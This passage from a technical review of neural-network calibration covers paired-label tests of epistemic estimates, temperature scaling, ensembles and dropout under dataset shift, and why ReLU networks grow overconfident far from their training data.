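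For the ensemble with outputs of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, two labels for the same input should agree 82% of the time. But they would also agree 82% of the time if the true probabilities were 0.1 for half of the inputs and 0.9 for the other half, and it takes four labels per input to tell these two cases apart. Each additional label per input makes the test finer, and it approaches a test of full higher-order calibration as the number of labels grows. The amount of data required also grows quickly, and for one of Ahdritz and colleagues' methods it increases as the number of classes raised to the power of the number of labels per input.

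In many applications, no second label is available. A patient either recovers or doesn't, and Ahdritz and colleagues accept that their method cannot be used for outcomes that occur only once. Two doctors can read the same X-ray, but their agreement shows how doctors label such scans, and they may both make the same mistake. Like every calibration test, the paired test averages over the kind of inputs the evaluator sampled. Johnson and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of pi. Their confidence measure should never exceed 1, but it occasionally reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the sampled answer was malformed and unlike the training data.

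### A procedure for practitioners

1. Set aside labelled data that neither the training nor any recalibration has used, from the same source as the inputs the model will meet in use. Aim for at least 10,000 cases if an error of two percentage points would matter.
2. Choose the definition that fits the decision. Top-prediction calibration is enough if people act only on the model's first answer. If they act on the probability of one particular disease, check that class separately. Reserve the whole vector for models with very few classes.
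3. Compute log loss and the Brier score, and compare them with those of a constant forecast at the base rates. A model that does no better has nothing to offer on individual inputs, however low its ECE.
4. Draw a reliability diagram with about 15 equal-count bins and print the number of predictions in each. Report ECE from the same bins. With more than two classes, add V-ECE if the evaluation covers more than the top prediction.
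5. Find out how large an ECE chance alone would produce. Resample the model's predictions, draw artificial labels from the stated probabilities, compute ECE, and repeat this a thousand times. For the 1,000 predictions in the example, a calibrated model would average about 0.016 and seldom exceed 0.03, so 0.056 is real miscalibration. The gap of 0.02 in the group at 0.60 could easily be noise.
6. Repeat the check for groups that matter, such as each hospital or each type of scanner, because opposite errors in two groups cancel in the total. Small groups need their own noise estimate.
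7. If the model is miscalibrated, recalibrate it on one part of the data and repeat the test on another.
8. For numerical predictions, report coverage at several levels together with the average width of the intervals. If they come from conformal prediction, check coverage again whenever the source of the data changes.
9. If anyone will rely on the model's epistemic estimate, collect a second independent label for a random sample of the test inputs. Average the product $(y_1 - p)(y_2 - p)$ and compare it with the average epistemic variance that the model reports. If the product is several times larger, the model knows less than its estimate implies.

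## Measured calibration on familiar and shifted data

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported that modern networks were no longer well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of an older design (LeNet) had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer network of a newer design (ResNet) was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy and its ECE was 16.5%. Most of the networks they tested, on images and on text, had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

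Guo and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the way networks minimise log loss. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, log loss on the test images got worse late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probabilities got worse as its accuracy improved. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It was also worse with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers to stabilise training. Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these factors was the cause.

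### Temperature scaling

The remedy they recommended has a single adjustable number, the temperature T.

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run it on held-out labelled data and store the scores $z$ that it computes for each class before the softmax.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest log loss on those data when the probabilities are $\text{softmax}(z/T)$.
4. For every new input, divide the scores by the same T before applying the softmax.

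A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. Neither changes which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. The search in step 3 takes a fraction of a second.

Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and a 152-layer ResNet's ECE on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections did no better on images. One, which fits a matrix to the held-out data, overfitted and raised the CIFAR-100 ECE to 25.5%. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration was simple in form, since adjusting one number removed most of it. They assumed that the held-out data and the test data came from the same distribution.

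With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change which inputs the model is more confident about. The probability of class A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/T}} ,$$

which increases with the difference $z_A - z_B$ at any positive T. Differences of 4 and 2 give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.88 at T = 1, and 0.88 and 0.73 at T = 2, so the first input stays ahead. AUROC therefore stays the same too. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about detectors of faked images, for which temperature scaling can change ECE, log loss and the Brier score substantially but leaves AUROC where it was.

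With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, because confidence also depends on how many other classes have scores close to the highest. Take one input with scores of 20, 19 and 0 and another with scores of 1.8, 0 and 0. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75, but at T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.55, so the first input now ranks higher. In practice, such changes do not seem to help selective prediction much. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that temperature scaling consistently improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but did not reduce the shortfall in selective accuracy. Deep ensembles did reduce it, because they ranked the inputs better.

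### Later architectures

By 2021, the most accurate image classifiers were no longer the worst calibrated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 models from 16 families. Two of the best-calibrated families were MLP-Mixer and vision transformers, which use an architecture first designed for language. Neither family uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that ResNets are built on. Both were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, and they remained better calibrated after temperature scaling.

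Within most families, the larger models had a slightly higher ECE on ImageNet, which agrees with Guo and colleagues. But the differences between families were too large for model size to explain, and the amount of training data did not explain them either. When Minderer and colleagues increased the number of images used to pretrain one ResNet from 1.3 million to 300 million, its ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 1.85%. They suspected that the architecture was responsible but did not isolate which part.

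Some newer models are underconfident. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that a version of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, classified 95.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with an average confidence of 90.4%. Lowering this model's confidence on the assumption that neural networks are always overconfident would worsen its calibration.

Minderer and colleagues also tested whether better calibration can make up for lower accuracy. They compared models from the same family on a selective prediction task with fixed penalties for mistakes and for abstaining. As long as the models abstained on no more than about 70% of inputs, the more accurate model had the lower total penalty.

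### Calibration under increasing corruption

All the figures so far, apart from the faked images, are for test images much like the training images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained models on clean data and tested them on increasingly distorted data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five intensities. These corruptions are covariate shifts, so the labels stay valid. A model that stayed calibrated would lose confidence as fast as it lost accuracy.

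The comparison covered seven methods. Four were a plain network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, and a deep ensemble of ten networks. The fifth was stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The last two applied dropout and variational inference only to the network's last layer, which takes less computation. For temperature scaling, T was fitted on clean validation data because a practitioner who cannot foresee the shift would have to do the same.

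The table gives the ECE, in percent, of the first four methods. Ovadia and colleagues computed quartiles over all the corrupted versions of each test set, so a quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile. The third data set, Criteo, records whether people clicked on online advertisements. They corrupted it by replacing a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

| Data | Quartile of ECE | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
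|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | lower | 5.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| | median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| | upper | 28.8 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | lower | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| | median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| | upper | 16.4 | 12.9 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| Criteo | lower | 4.1 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| | median | 9.7 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| | upper | 13.5 | 14.9 | 11.6 | 14.1 |

On the two image sets, the methods had similar calibration under mild corruption but differed widely under severe corruption. Temperature scaling did well at first but got worse as corruption increased, because a fixed temperature can only correct the overconfidence present in the validation data. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90 on clean images, and heavy noise lowers these to 0.85 and 0.55. A temperature that removes the 0.05 gap on clean images will leave most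 of the 0.30 gap on noisy ones.

Ensembles of ten networks were the best calibrated on corrupted images. Doubling the number of filters in a plain or dropout network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage was not simply due to having more parameters. Most of the benefit came from the first five members. Even so, the ensemble's ECE on CIFAR-10 was above 11% for a quarter of the corrupted sets.

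Dropout came second on ECE, but its median Brier score on ImageNet was 0.754, worse than the plain network's 0.733, temperature scaling's 0.726 and the ensemble's 0.667. Dropout's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well on ImageNet, but its predictions were less informative.

The methods ranked differently on the advertising data. Temperature scaling was worse than no correction, the ensemble's ECE was about the same as the plain network's, and dropout had the lowest median ECE. The ensemble still had the best Brier score until more than 60% of the categorical entries were random, when dropout overtook it. Ovadia and colleagues also tested the methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which they rotated or moved sideways. Variational inference was the least accurate method on the clean images but had the best Brier score under strong shift. They could not get variational inference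 to work on ImageNet, and they warned that rankings on MNIST do not carry over to other data.

### Did the ranking hold?

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a slightly different ResNet, four networks per ensemble and four dropout passes. Its results for single networks, dropout and ensembles closely matched the original results on both clean images and images at the highest level of corruption.

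An ensemble's absolute calibration error depends on its members. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) tested deep ensembles on corrupted images from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the ensemble's ECE rose above 16%, while the paper's own method stayed near 5% to 6%. For pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet, the ensemble's ECE was about 1% to 2%, while a single transformer's rose from 4% to 10% as corruption increased.

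Minderer and colleagues had already found that calibration deteriorates more slowly in vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than in other families. On corrupted images, larger models tended to be better calibrated than smaller ones, the reverse of the pattern on uncorrupted images. The families that best combined accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also did so on several naturally shifted image sets. Ovadia and colleagues reached a seemingly contrary conclusion, that good calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data, but they compared methods applied to one architecture, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared architectures. Some of those methods, such as temperature scaling, improve the test result without changing what the network has learned.

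Artificial corruptions may also be a poor guide to the shifts that happen in practice. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as mammograms from different scanners and tissue slides that laboratories had stained differently. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than single networks, whichever correction they used. Roschewitz and colleagues didn't test dropout or other Bayesian methods, but they cite *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) as finding that ensembling was more robust to shift than any single Bayesian method. The evidence that ensembles outperform single networks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that dropout ranks second.

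Roschewitz and colleagues also found that classifiers that started from large pretrained models were much better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. This is compatible with Minderer and colleagues' finding that the amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration, since they compared different amounts of pretraining for one kind of ResNet and measured calibration on familiar images.

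For single networks, Roschewitz and colleagues made temperature scaling more robust by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data used to fit the temperature, in a proportion of about one to ten. This simple change improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks and worked at least as well as a method designed for shifted data, but it often made calibration worse on familiar images. The same temperature is applied to both kinds of input, and one high enough for shifted images is likely to make the network underconfident on familiar ones.

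### Why averaging can make an ensemble underconfident

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members tends to lower confidence. This improves calibration when the members are overconfident, as the plain networks of 2019 were, but worsens it when they are already calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) explains why.

Suppose two networks classify photographs of cats and dogs, and one has learned to use the ears as its clue and the other the fur. Each gives "cat" a probability of 0.75 if its clue points to a cat and 0.25 if it doesn't. The four combinations of clues are equally common.

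| Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | True share of cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Network 1 is calibrated because it gives 0.75 to the photographs in the first two rows, where the share of cats averages 0.75. Network 2 is also calibrated. But when both networks give 0.75, the photograph is always of a cat, and the ensemble's average is still 0.75. Two independent clues that agree are stronger evidence than either alone, but averaging them doesn't raise the probability. The ensemble is therefore underconfident by 0.25 on half of the photographs, so its ECE is 0.125, while each network's is zero.

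Rahaman and Thiery give a general formula for two classes. Let $D(p)$ be the Brier score that a model actually gets minus the score it would expect if its own probabilities were right:

$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\,[(y - p)^2] - \mathbb{E}\,[p(1 - p)] .$$

A calibrated model has $D = 0$. A positive value means that the model does worse than its probabilities imply, which is overconfidence, and a negative value means underconfidence. For the average $\bar p$ of M members,

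$$D(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} D(p_m) \;-\; \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}\,[(p_i - p_j)^2] .$$

The last term is zero only if all the members agree on every input. If they are calibrated but disagree on any input, $D(\bar p)$ is negative and the ensemble cannot be calibrated. In the example, $D(\bar p)$ is −0.0625. The ensemble becomes more underconfident as its members become more varied, even though that variety is what makes ensembles useful.

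The ensemble in the example is nevertheless the better forecaster. Its Brier score is 0.156, against 0.188 for each member, because it separates the clear cases from the doubtful ones. It needs to be recalibrated after the averaging, a method Rahaman and Thiery call pool-then-calibrate. They average the members' probabilities and then fit one temperature to the logarithms of the averages on held-out data. A temperature of 0.2 would change the 0.75 in the first row to 0.996 and leave 0.5 unchanged. In their experiments the best temperature was always below 1, so recalibration made the ensemble more confident.

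They tested the order of the two steps on the full CIFAR-100 data.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.78 |
| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the temperature-scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.86 |
| Pool-then-calibrate | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.77 |

In the first two rows, averaging reduces the ECE of overconfident networks, the result that gave ensembles their reputation. In the next two rows, averaging raises it from 2.1% to 13.2%. Recalibrating after averaging brings it down to 3.4% and gives the best log loss. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) confirms that a related method does about as well. That method applies one shared temperature to all the members before averaging, but chooses the temperature that gives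 the best averaged prediction.

Monte Carlo dropout also averages predictions and has the same problem. Rahaman and Thiery trained dropout networks on CIFAR-100 with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. Averaging twenty of them raised ECE from 4.9% to 9.1%. Averaging underconfident networks can still worsen calibration when the images are corrupted. When trained with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested on noisy ones, single networks had an ECE of 6.6%, a plain ensemble 15.1%, and a recalibrated ensemble 1.7%. In the experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, however, ensembles did best under corruption.

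Roschewitz and colleagues compared the two orders under real shifts. Temperature scaling after averaging gave better calibration on familiar data for five of the eight tasks, while scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data throughout. This may be because, as the formula suggests, averaging calibrated members leaves the ensemble underconfident on familiar inputs, which offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift brings. If so, the benefit depends on the two errors being of similar size. These results favor recalibrating last when the data are expected to stay the same, and give some reason to recalibrate first when a shift is expected.

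### Averages and single inputs

Each of these results is an average over one test set, so it can hide poor calibration on some of the images. Rahaman and Thiery sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by their distance from the nearest training image, measured in a representation that a separate network had learned without labels. The ensemble's entropy rose with distance, as it should, but accuracy fell faster than confidence, so overconfidence was greatest for the images least like the training data. This happened at every strength of mixup they tried.

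A correction fitted to a whole data set has the same limitation. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images and assign a confidence to each pixel. Within an image, pixels with higher confidence tended to have smaller errors, but the models were overconfident. A formula with two constants, fitted for each model and data set, removed most of the overconfidence on average but was inaccurate for individual scenes. Errors spread more widely in some scenes than in others, and the audit found no way to predict the spread for a new scene without labels.

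Recalibration can also appear to improve detection without doing so. After recalibrating an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, Rahaman and Thiery found that the difference in median entropy between familiar images and images of unfamiliar classes had grown from 0.36 to 0.52. But changing the temperature changes the scale of the scores, so the difference between the medians can grow even if the two groups overlap as much as before.

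Ovadia and colleagues also tested the models on inputs from classes absent from their training data, for which ECE has no useful meaning. Most of the methods trained on handwritten digits made confident predictions on images from a completely different data set. In a test with genetic sequences, the researchers trained classifiers on 10 classes of bacteria and added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Ensembles again did best, but more than a third of their predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong.

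## What theory predicts far from the training data

A network's architecture alone can make it confident about unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large class of networks, including ordinary ResNets, confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. Other researchers then examined whether averaging the predictions of several networks removes the problem, and what the spread among those predictions measures.

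### One network along a ray

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. In a network of ReLUs and linear layers, these kinks divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input's features, so the network is piecewise linear.

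Suppose a classifier sorts animals into cats and dogs by weight alone, and has trained on animals between 3 and 30 kg. It has a single ReLU, and the difference between its two scores at a weight of $x$ kg is

$$d(x) = z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}} = -2 + 0.25\,\max(0,\,x - 6), \qquad P(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d(x)}} .$$

| Weight | Score difference | P(dog) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | −2 | 0.12 |
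| 14 kg | 0 | 0.50 |
| 22 kg | 2 | 0.88 |
| 30 kg | 4 | 0.98 |
| 500 kg | 121.5 | 1, to more than 50 decimal places |

The probabilities look sensible up to 30 kg. But the only kink is at 6 kg, so the score difference keeps growing by 0.25 per kilogram above that weight, and the classifier gives a horse a probability of almost 1 of being a dog.

The general proof follows the same idea.

1. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a ray.
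2. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back to it later. From some point on, it stays in one region for good.
3. In that region the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where the slopes $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change.
4. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of every other class by an amount proportional to $\alpha$, so the softmax gives it a probability that tends to 1.

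The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the final region. In the example, a second ReLU could break this condition by subtracting $0.25\,\max(0, x - 30)$. The two slopes would then cancel, and P(dog) would stay at 0.98 for every animal above 30 kg. Hein and colleagues think that such exact cancellation hardly ever happens in a normally trained network. With a weight of 0.249 instead of 0.25, a slope of 0.001 remains, and the confidence slowly rises to 0.9999 at about 5,200 kg. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how far away an input must be before the confidence gets close to its limit.

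Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing 121.5 by any reasonable temperature still leaves a large number. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, since the confidence for the horse is higher than for any animal in the training data. The overconfidence depends on how the network computes its class scores, not only on the softmax. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose hidden units respond only to inputs near a training example. Far from all the examples, every class score goes to zero and the softmax gives the classes equal probabilities.

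The proof covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLUs and the usual kinds of pooling. It does not cover transformers, whose attention layers multiply functions of the input together and so are not piecewise linear. It also needs inputs that can grow without limit, such as laboratory values or sums of money. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Images of unfamiliar objects are also not scaled-up versions of familiar images.

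For images, they proposed filling half of each training batch with noise images and training the network to give all classes equal probabilities on them. In the stronger version, an optimiser first alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible. In experiments, this lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated sets of photographs, with similar accuracy on the original task, but there is no guarantee that it will do so in general.

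### Several networks along the same ray

Gal and Ghahramani hoped that networks that agree on the training data would disagree beyond it, making their average prediction less extreme. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) study what happens to that average as one feature of the input grows and the others stay fixed. Their analysis covers any finite number of ReLU networks, whether ensemble members or passes of Monte Carlo dropout. They prove that four uncertainty scores each converge to a fixed value: the highest class probability, the variance of the networks' outputs, total entropy, and mutual information.

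This happens because each network ends up in its own final region, where its output stops changing. For example, if five networks classify animals as cats or dogs by weight, each is practically certain of its answer for a 500 kg horse, so averaging their predictions amounts to counting votes. If all five vote for "dog", total entropy and disagreement are both 0. A vote of four to one gives a total entropy of 0.72 bits, and a vote of three to two gives 0.97 bits. All of this entropy comes from disagreement, because the individual networks have none. A 5,000 kg elephant gets the same score as the horse, even though it is ten times as far from the training data.

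Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. The theorem alone supports a weaker conclusion, because a score that settles at a fixed value may settle at a high one. If five networks split three to two, for example, their disagreement would be a good warning. Whether the score settles high depends on whether the networks' slopes point in different directions, which the theorem does not determine. Ulmer and Cinà say the link between the final score and the diversity of the networks remains to be explored.

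The proof also assumes that every class score in each network's final region changes with the growing feature, so that no slope is zero. This can fail when a decision boundary runs parallel to that feature's axis. In one two-dimensional example, Ulmer and Cinà found at least one zero slope at about 6% of the points they plotted. They did not extend the proof to categorical features or to the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models. When they trained models on two interlocking crescents of points, a plain ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout both produced large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent in an "anchored" ensemble, which is trained in a way that promotes differences among its members.

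### A Bayesian last layer

A handful of networks may all vote the same way by chance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the handful with a normal distribution over the weights and showed that it is enough to do this for the last layer. If the score difference between two classes has mean $m$ and variance $v$, a standard approximation for the averaged probability is

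$$P \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}} .$$

Far from the data, $m$ and the standard deviation $\sqrt{v}$ both grow in proportion to distance. Their ratio therefore levels off, and the confidence levels off at a value below 1.

In the animal example, suppose the weight of 0.25 is uncertain, with a standard deviation of $s$. For very heavy animals, $m$ is about $0.25x$ and $\sqrt{v}$ is about $sx$, so the exponent tends to $-0.25/(0.627s)$. With $s = 0.25$, the classifier's confidence that a horse is a dog is limited to 0.83. This is compatible with Ulmer and Cinà's theorem. Each value of the uncertain weight gives a network whose confidence in "dog" approaches 1 for very heavy animals if the weight is positive and 0 if it is negative. The exact limit of the averaged confidence is therefore the probability that the weight is positive, which is 0.84.

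The limit can still be high. Data on six times as many cats and dogs would typically reduce $s$ to about 0.1, and the formula would then give 0.98 for the horse. The extra data would contain no information about horses, but it would determine the slope more precisely, so the network would extrapolate with more confidence. The word "fixes" in the title therefore overstates the result. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence stays below 1, which is much weaker than showing that it falls to one half.

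Their method can start from an already trained network and build the normal distribution around the weights that training found, a procedure called a Laplace approximation. Under the formula above, this does not move the boundary between the two classes, so accuracy does not suffer. The proof covers real ReLU networks, but only with two classes, normally distributed weights and the approximate formula. For more classes, Kristiadi and colleagues relied on experiments.

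### Dropout and the amount of data

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should also shrink as evidence accumulates. Osband objected in 2016 that the spread from Monte Carlo dropout need not shrink, because the user sets the dropout rate in advance. The problem appears even in a linear model that estimates a single average.

Suppose the model's prediction is the sum of $K$ weights, and dropout keeps each weight with probability $q$ and otherwise sets it to zero. The model trains on noisy observations whose average is $\bar y$. With squared error, the expected loss is smallest when every weight equals

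$$w = \frac{\bar y}{qK + 1 - q},$$

and the standard deviation of the predictions over many dropout passes is $w\sqrt{K q (1-q)}$. The number of observations does not appear in either expression. The table gives this spread for $K = 100$ and $\bar y = 10$, next to the correct posterior standard deviation for observations with a noise of 1 and no prior knowledge.

| Observations | Correct | Dropping 10% of weights | Dropping 50% of weights |
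|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 10 million | 0.0003 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

With 10 observations, a dropout rate of 10% gives almost exactly the right spread, by coincidence. The spread is also proportional to $\bar y$, so if the observations average 0, the spread is 0, which implies complete certainty even after a single observation.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the objection to dropout for any architecture. Their lemma says that duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because the training objective averages over the examples. The spread of a dropout model's predictions is therefore the same whether the data set contains each example once or a thousand times. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived", since real data sets do not grow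 by exact duplication. Examples with new inputs change the weights and may change the spread, so the lemma shows only that the spread need not shrink as data are added.

Defenders of dropout can answer that the rate is part of the approximation and should depend on the data. In the example above, a dropout rate of about $1/n$ after $n$ observations (10% for 10 observations and 0.1% for 1,000) would give the correct spread. Concrete dropout, a method developed by Gal and colleagues, follows this approach by learning a separate rate for each layer during training. Noise in the weights makes every observation harder to fit, so the total penalty for noise grows with the data. The term in the objective that favours randomness does not grow, so the learned rate tends to fall as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but they point out that there is no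 guarantee of how quickly the spread approaches the exact answer.

In one small test, learned dropout rates did not solve the problem. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to travel from the left half of a 12 by 4 grid to a target in the right half. In the test, the agents started in the right half and the target was in the left, which produced situations they had never met. Neither ordinary dropout nor concrete dropout gave an uncertainty that fell consistently over 10,000 rounds of training, and with concrete dropout it sometimes rose. At some stages, both methods gave lower uncertainty for the reversed task than for the familiar one. Sedlmeier and colleagues left open whether this was a general weakness of dropout or was specific to their environment.

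Dropout can also miss gaps between clusters of data, as Foong and colleagues showed. For a network with one hidden layer, the argument takes a few lines. Let dropout act on the hidden units, where unit $i$ has output $h_i(x) = \max(0,\,u_i \cdot x + c_i)$ and outgoing weight $w_i$. The variance of the network's output is then

$$q(1-q)\sum_i w_i^2\, h_i(x)^2 .$$

Each $h_i(x)^2$ is a convex function of $x$, so the variance is convex too, and at the midpoint between two inputs it cannot exceed the average of its values at those inputs. If dropout gives low variance for small cats and for large dogs, it must also give low variance for every weight in between, even if the training data contain no such animals. A correct posterior could have higher variance there. This argument holds exactly for one hidden layer, but a deeper network's variance need not be convex.

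### What exact inference would add

Dropout and the Laplace approximation only approximate Bayesian inference, but exact inference would not necessarily flag unfamiliar inputs either. D'Angelo and Henning make this argument for neural networks, and a spring provides a simpler example.

Suppose an engineer hangs a 10 kg load from a spring many times and measures how far it stretches. Her model assumes that the stretch is proportional to the load, with an unknown stiffness. Under exact inference, the posterior standard deviation of the predicted stretch is then also proportional to the load, so it is ten times smaller at 1 kg, where she has no measurements, than at 10 kg, where she has many. This is right if the spring fits the model, but badly wrong if the spring has some slack that the model leaves out. She can't use the posterior to tell which is true, because the prior allows only straight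 lines through zero.

A network's architecture and the prior on its weights determine which functions are plausible before any data arrive. Whether the posterior widens at an unfamiliar input depends on how much those functions can vary there once they fit the training data. With a Bayesian last layer, for example, confidence levels off at 0.83 or 0.98 because, under the prior, a straight line continues forever and only its slope is uncertain.

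Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) get a different result by using a different prior. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, they add a random function to the trained network, built from infinitely many ReLUs whose kinks lie further and further out. It has mean zero, almost no variance near the training data, and a variance that grows with the cube of the distance. The mean score still grows only in proportion to distance, so the ratio in the exponent falls to zero as $1/\sqrt{x}$, and the horse ends up with equal probabilities for "cat" and "dog". They prove the corresponding result for any number of classes. Adding the function does not require retraining or change the network's mean scores.

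The extra uncertainty comes from the added function, which depends only on how far the input is from the centre of the data. Using it assumes that anything distant is unknown. This is reasonable for measurements such as weight in kilograms but less so for photographs, where the distance between pixel values is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also apply the function to the network's internal representations of the input.

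### Can more data always reduce epistemic uncertainty?

If the engineer's model allows for slack, no number of measurements at 10 kg will settle how far the spring stretches at 1 kg. She has to hang a different weight. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a similar example to challenge the many researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as reducible uncertainty. Kendall and Gal, for instance, wrote that enough data would explain it away.

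In Young's example, two regions of inputs can be pictured as a red coin and a blue coin in a box. The red coin is fair, and the blue coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The training data are all tosses of the red coin, but the model must predict a toss of the blue one. The uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is mutual information, because knowing which blue coin was in the box would remove it. The standard measure therefore classifies it as entirely epistemic. A single toss of the blue coin would remove this uncertainty, but it would still be 1 bit after a million more tosses of the red coin.

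Young concludes that this uncertainty is epistemic if epistemic uncertainty is measured as mutual information, but not if it is defined as whatever more training data would remove, so the measure and the definition contradict each other. Young proposes three categories: uncertainty that more of the same data can remove, uncertainty that only a different source of data can remove, and aleatoric uncertainty.

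Young anticipates an easy reply. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen called uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees some way to reduce it, and tossing the blue coin would reduce it, so the contradiction disappears under their definition. Young answers that people still use the narrower definition in practice, even if few researchers would defend it. For example, some developers validate an epistemic estimate by checking that it falls as the training set grows, and some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same kind of data. The theorem is therefore a good objection to these practices but a weak one to the concept of epistemic uncertainty.

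One might also object that real training data seldom exclude a region completely. Young shows that if a region is rare but not absent, the uncertainty does fall with more data, but at a rate that depends on how often the region appears. If one toss in a million is of the blue coin, 10,000 tosses have only a 1% chance of including a blue-coin toss.

More data can even increase the mutual information. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins out of sight. Knowing the first result would not help us predict the second, so the mutual information between them is 0. Then we learn that the two results match. The second is still equally likely to be heads or tails, but the first would now determine it, so the mutual information has risen to 1 bit. Our total uncertainty about the second result is unchanged, but it has moved from the aleatoric term of the formula to the epistemic term.

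### What random starting weights contribute

If the members of an ensemble were true posterior samples, half would predict heads for the blue coin in the box and half would predict tails, for a disagreement of 1 bit. Young proves that real ensembles can depart from this in either direction, depending on how they are trained.

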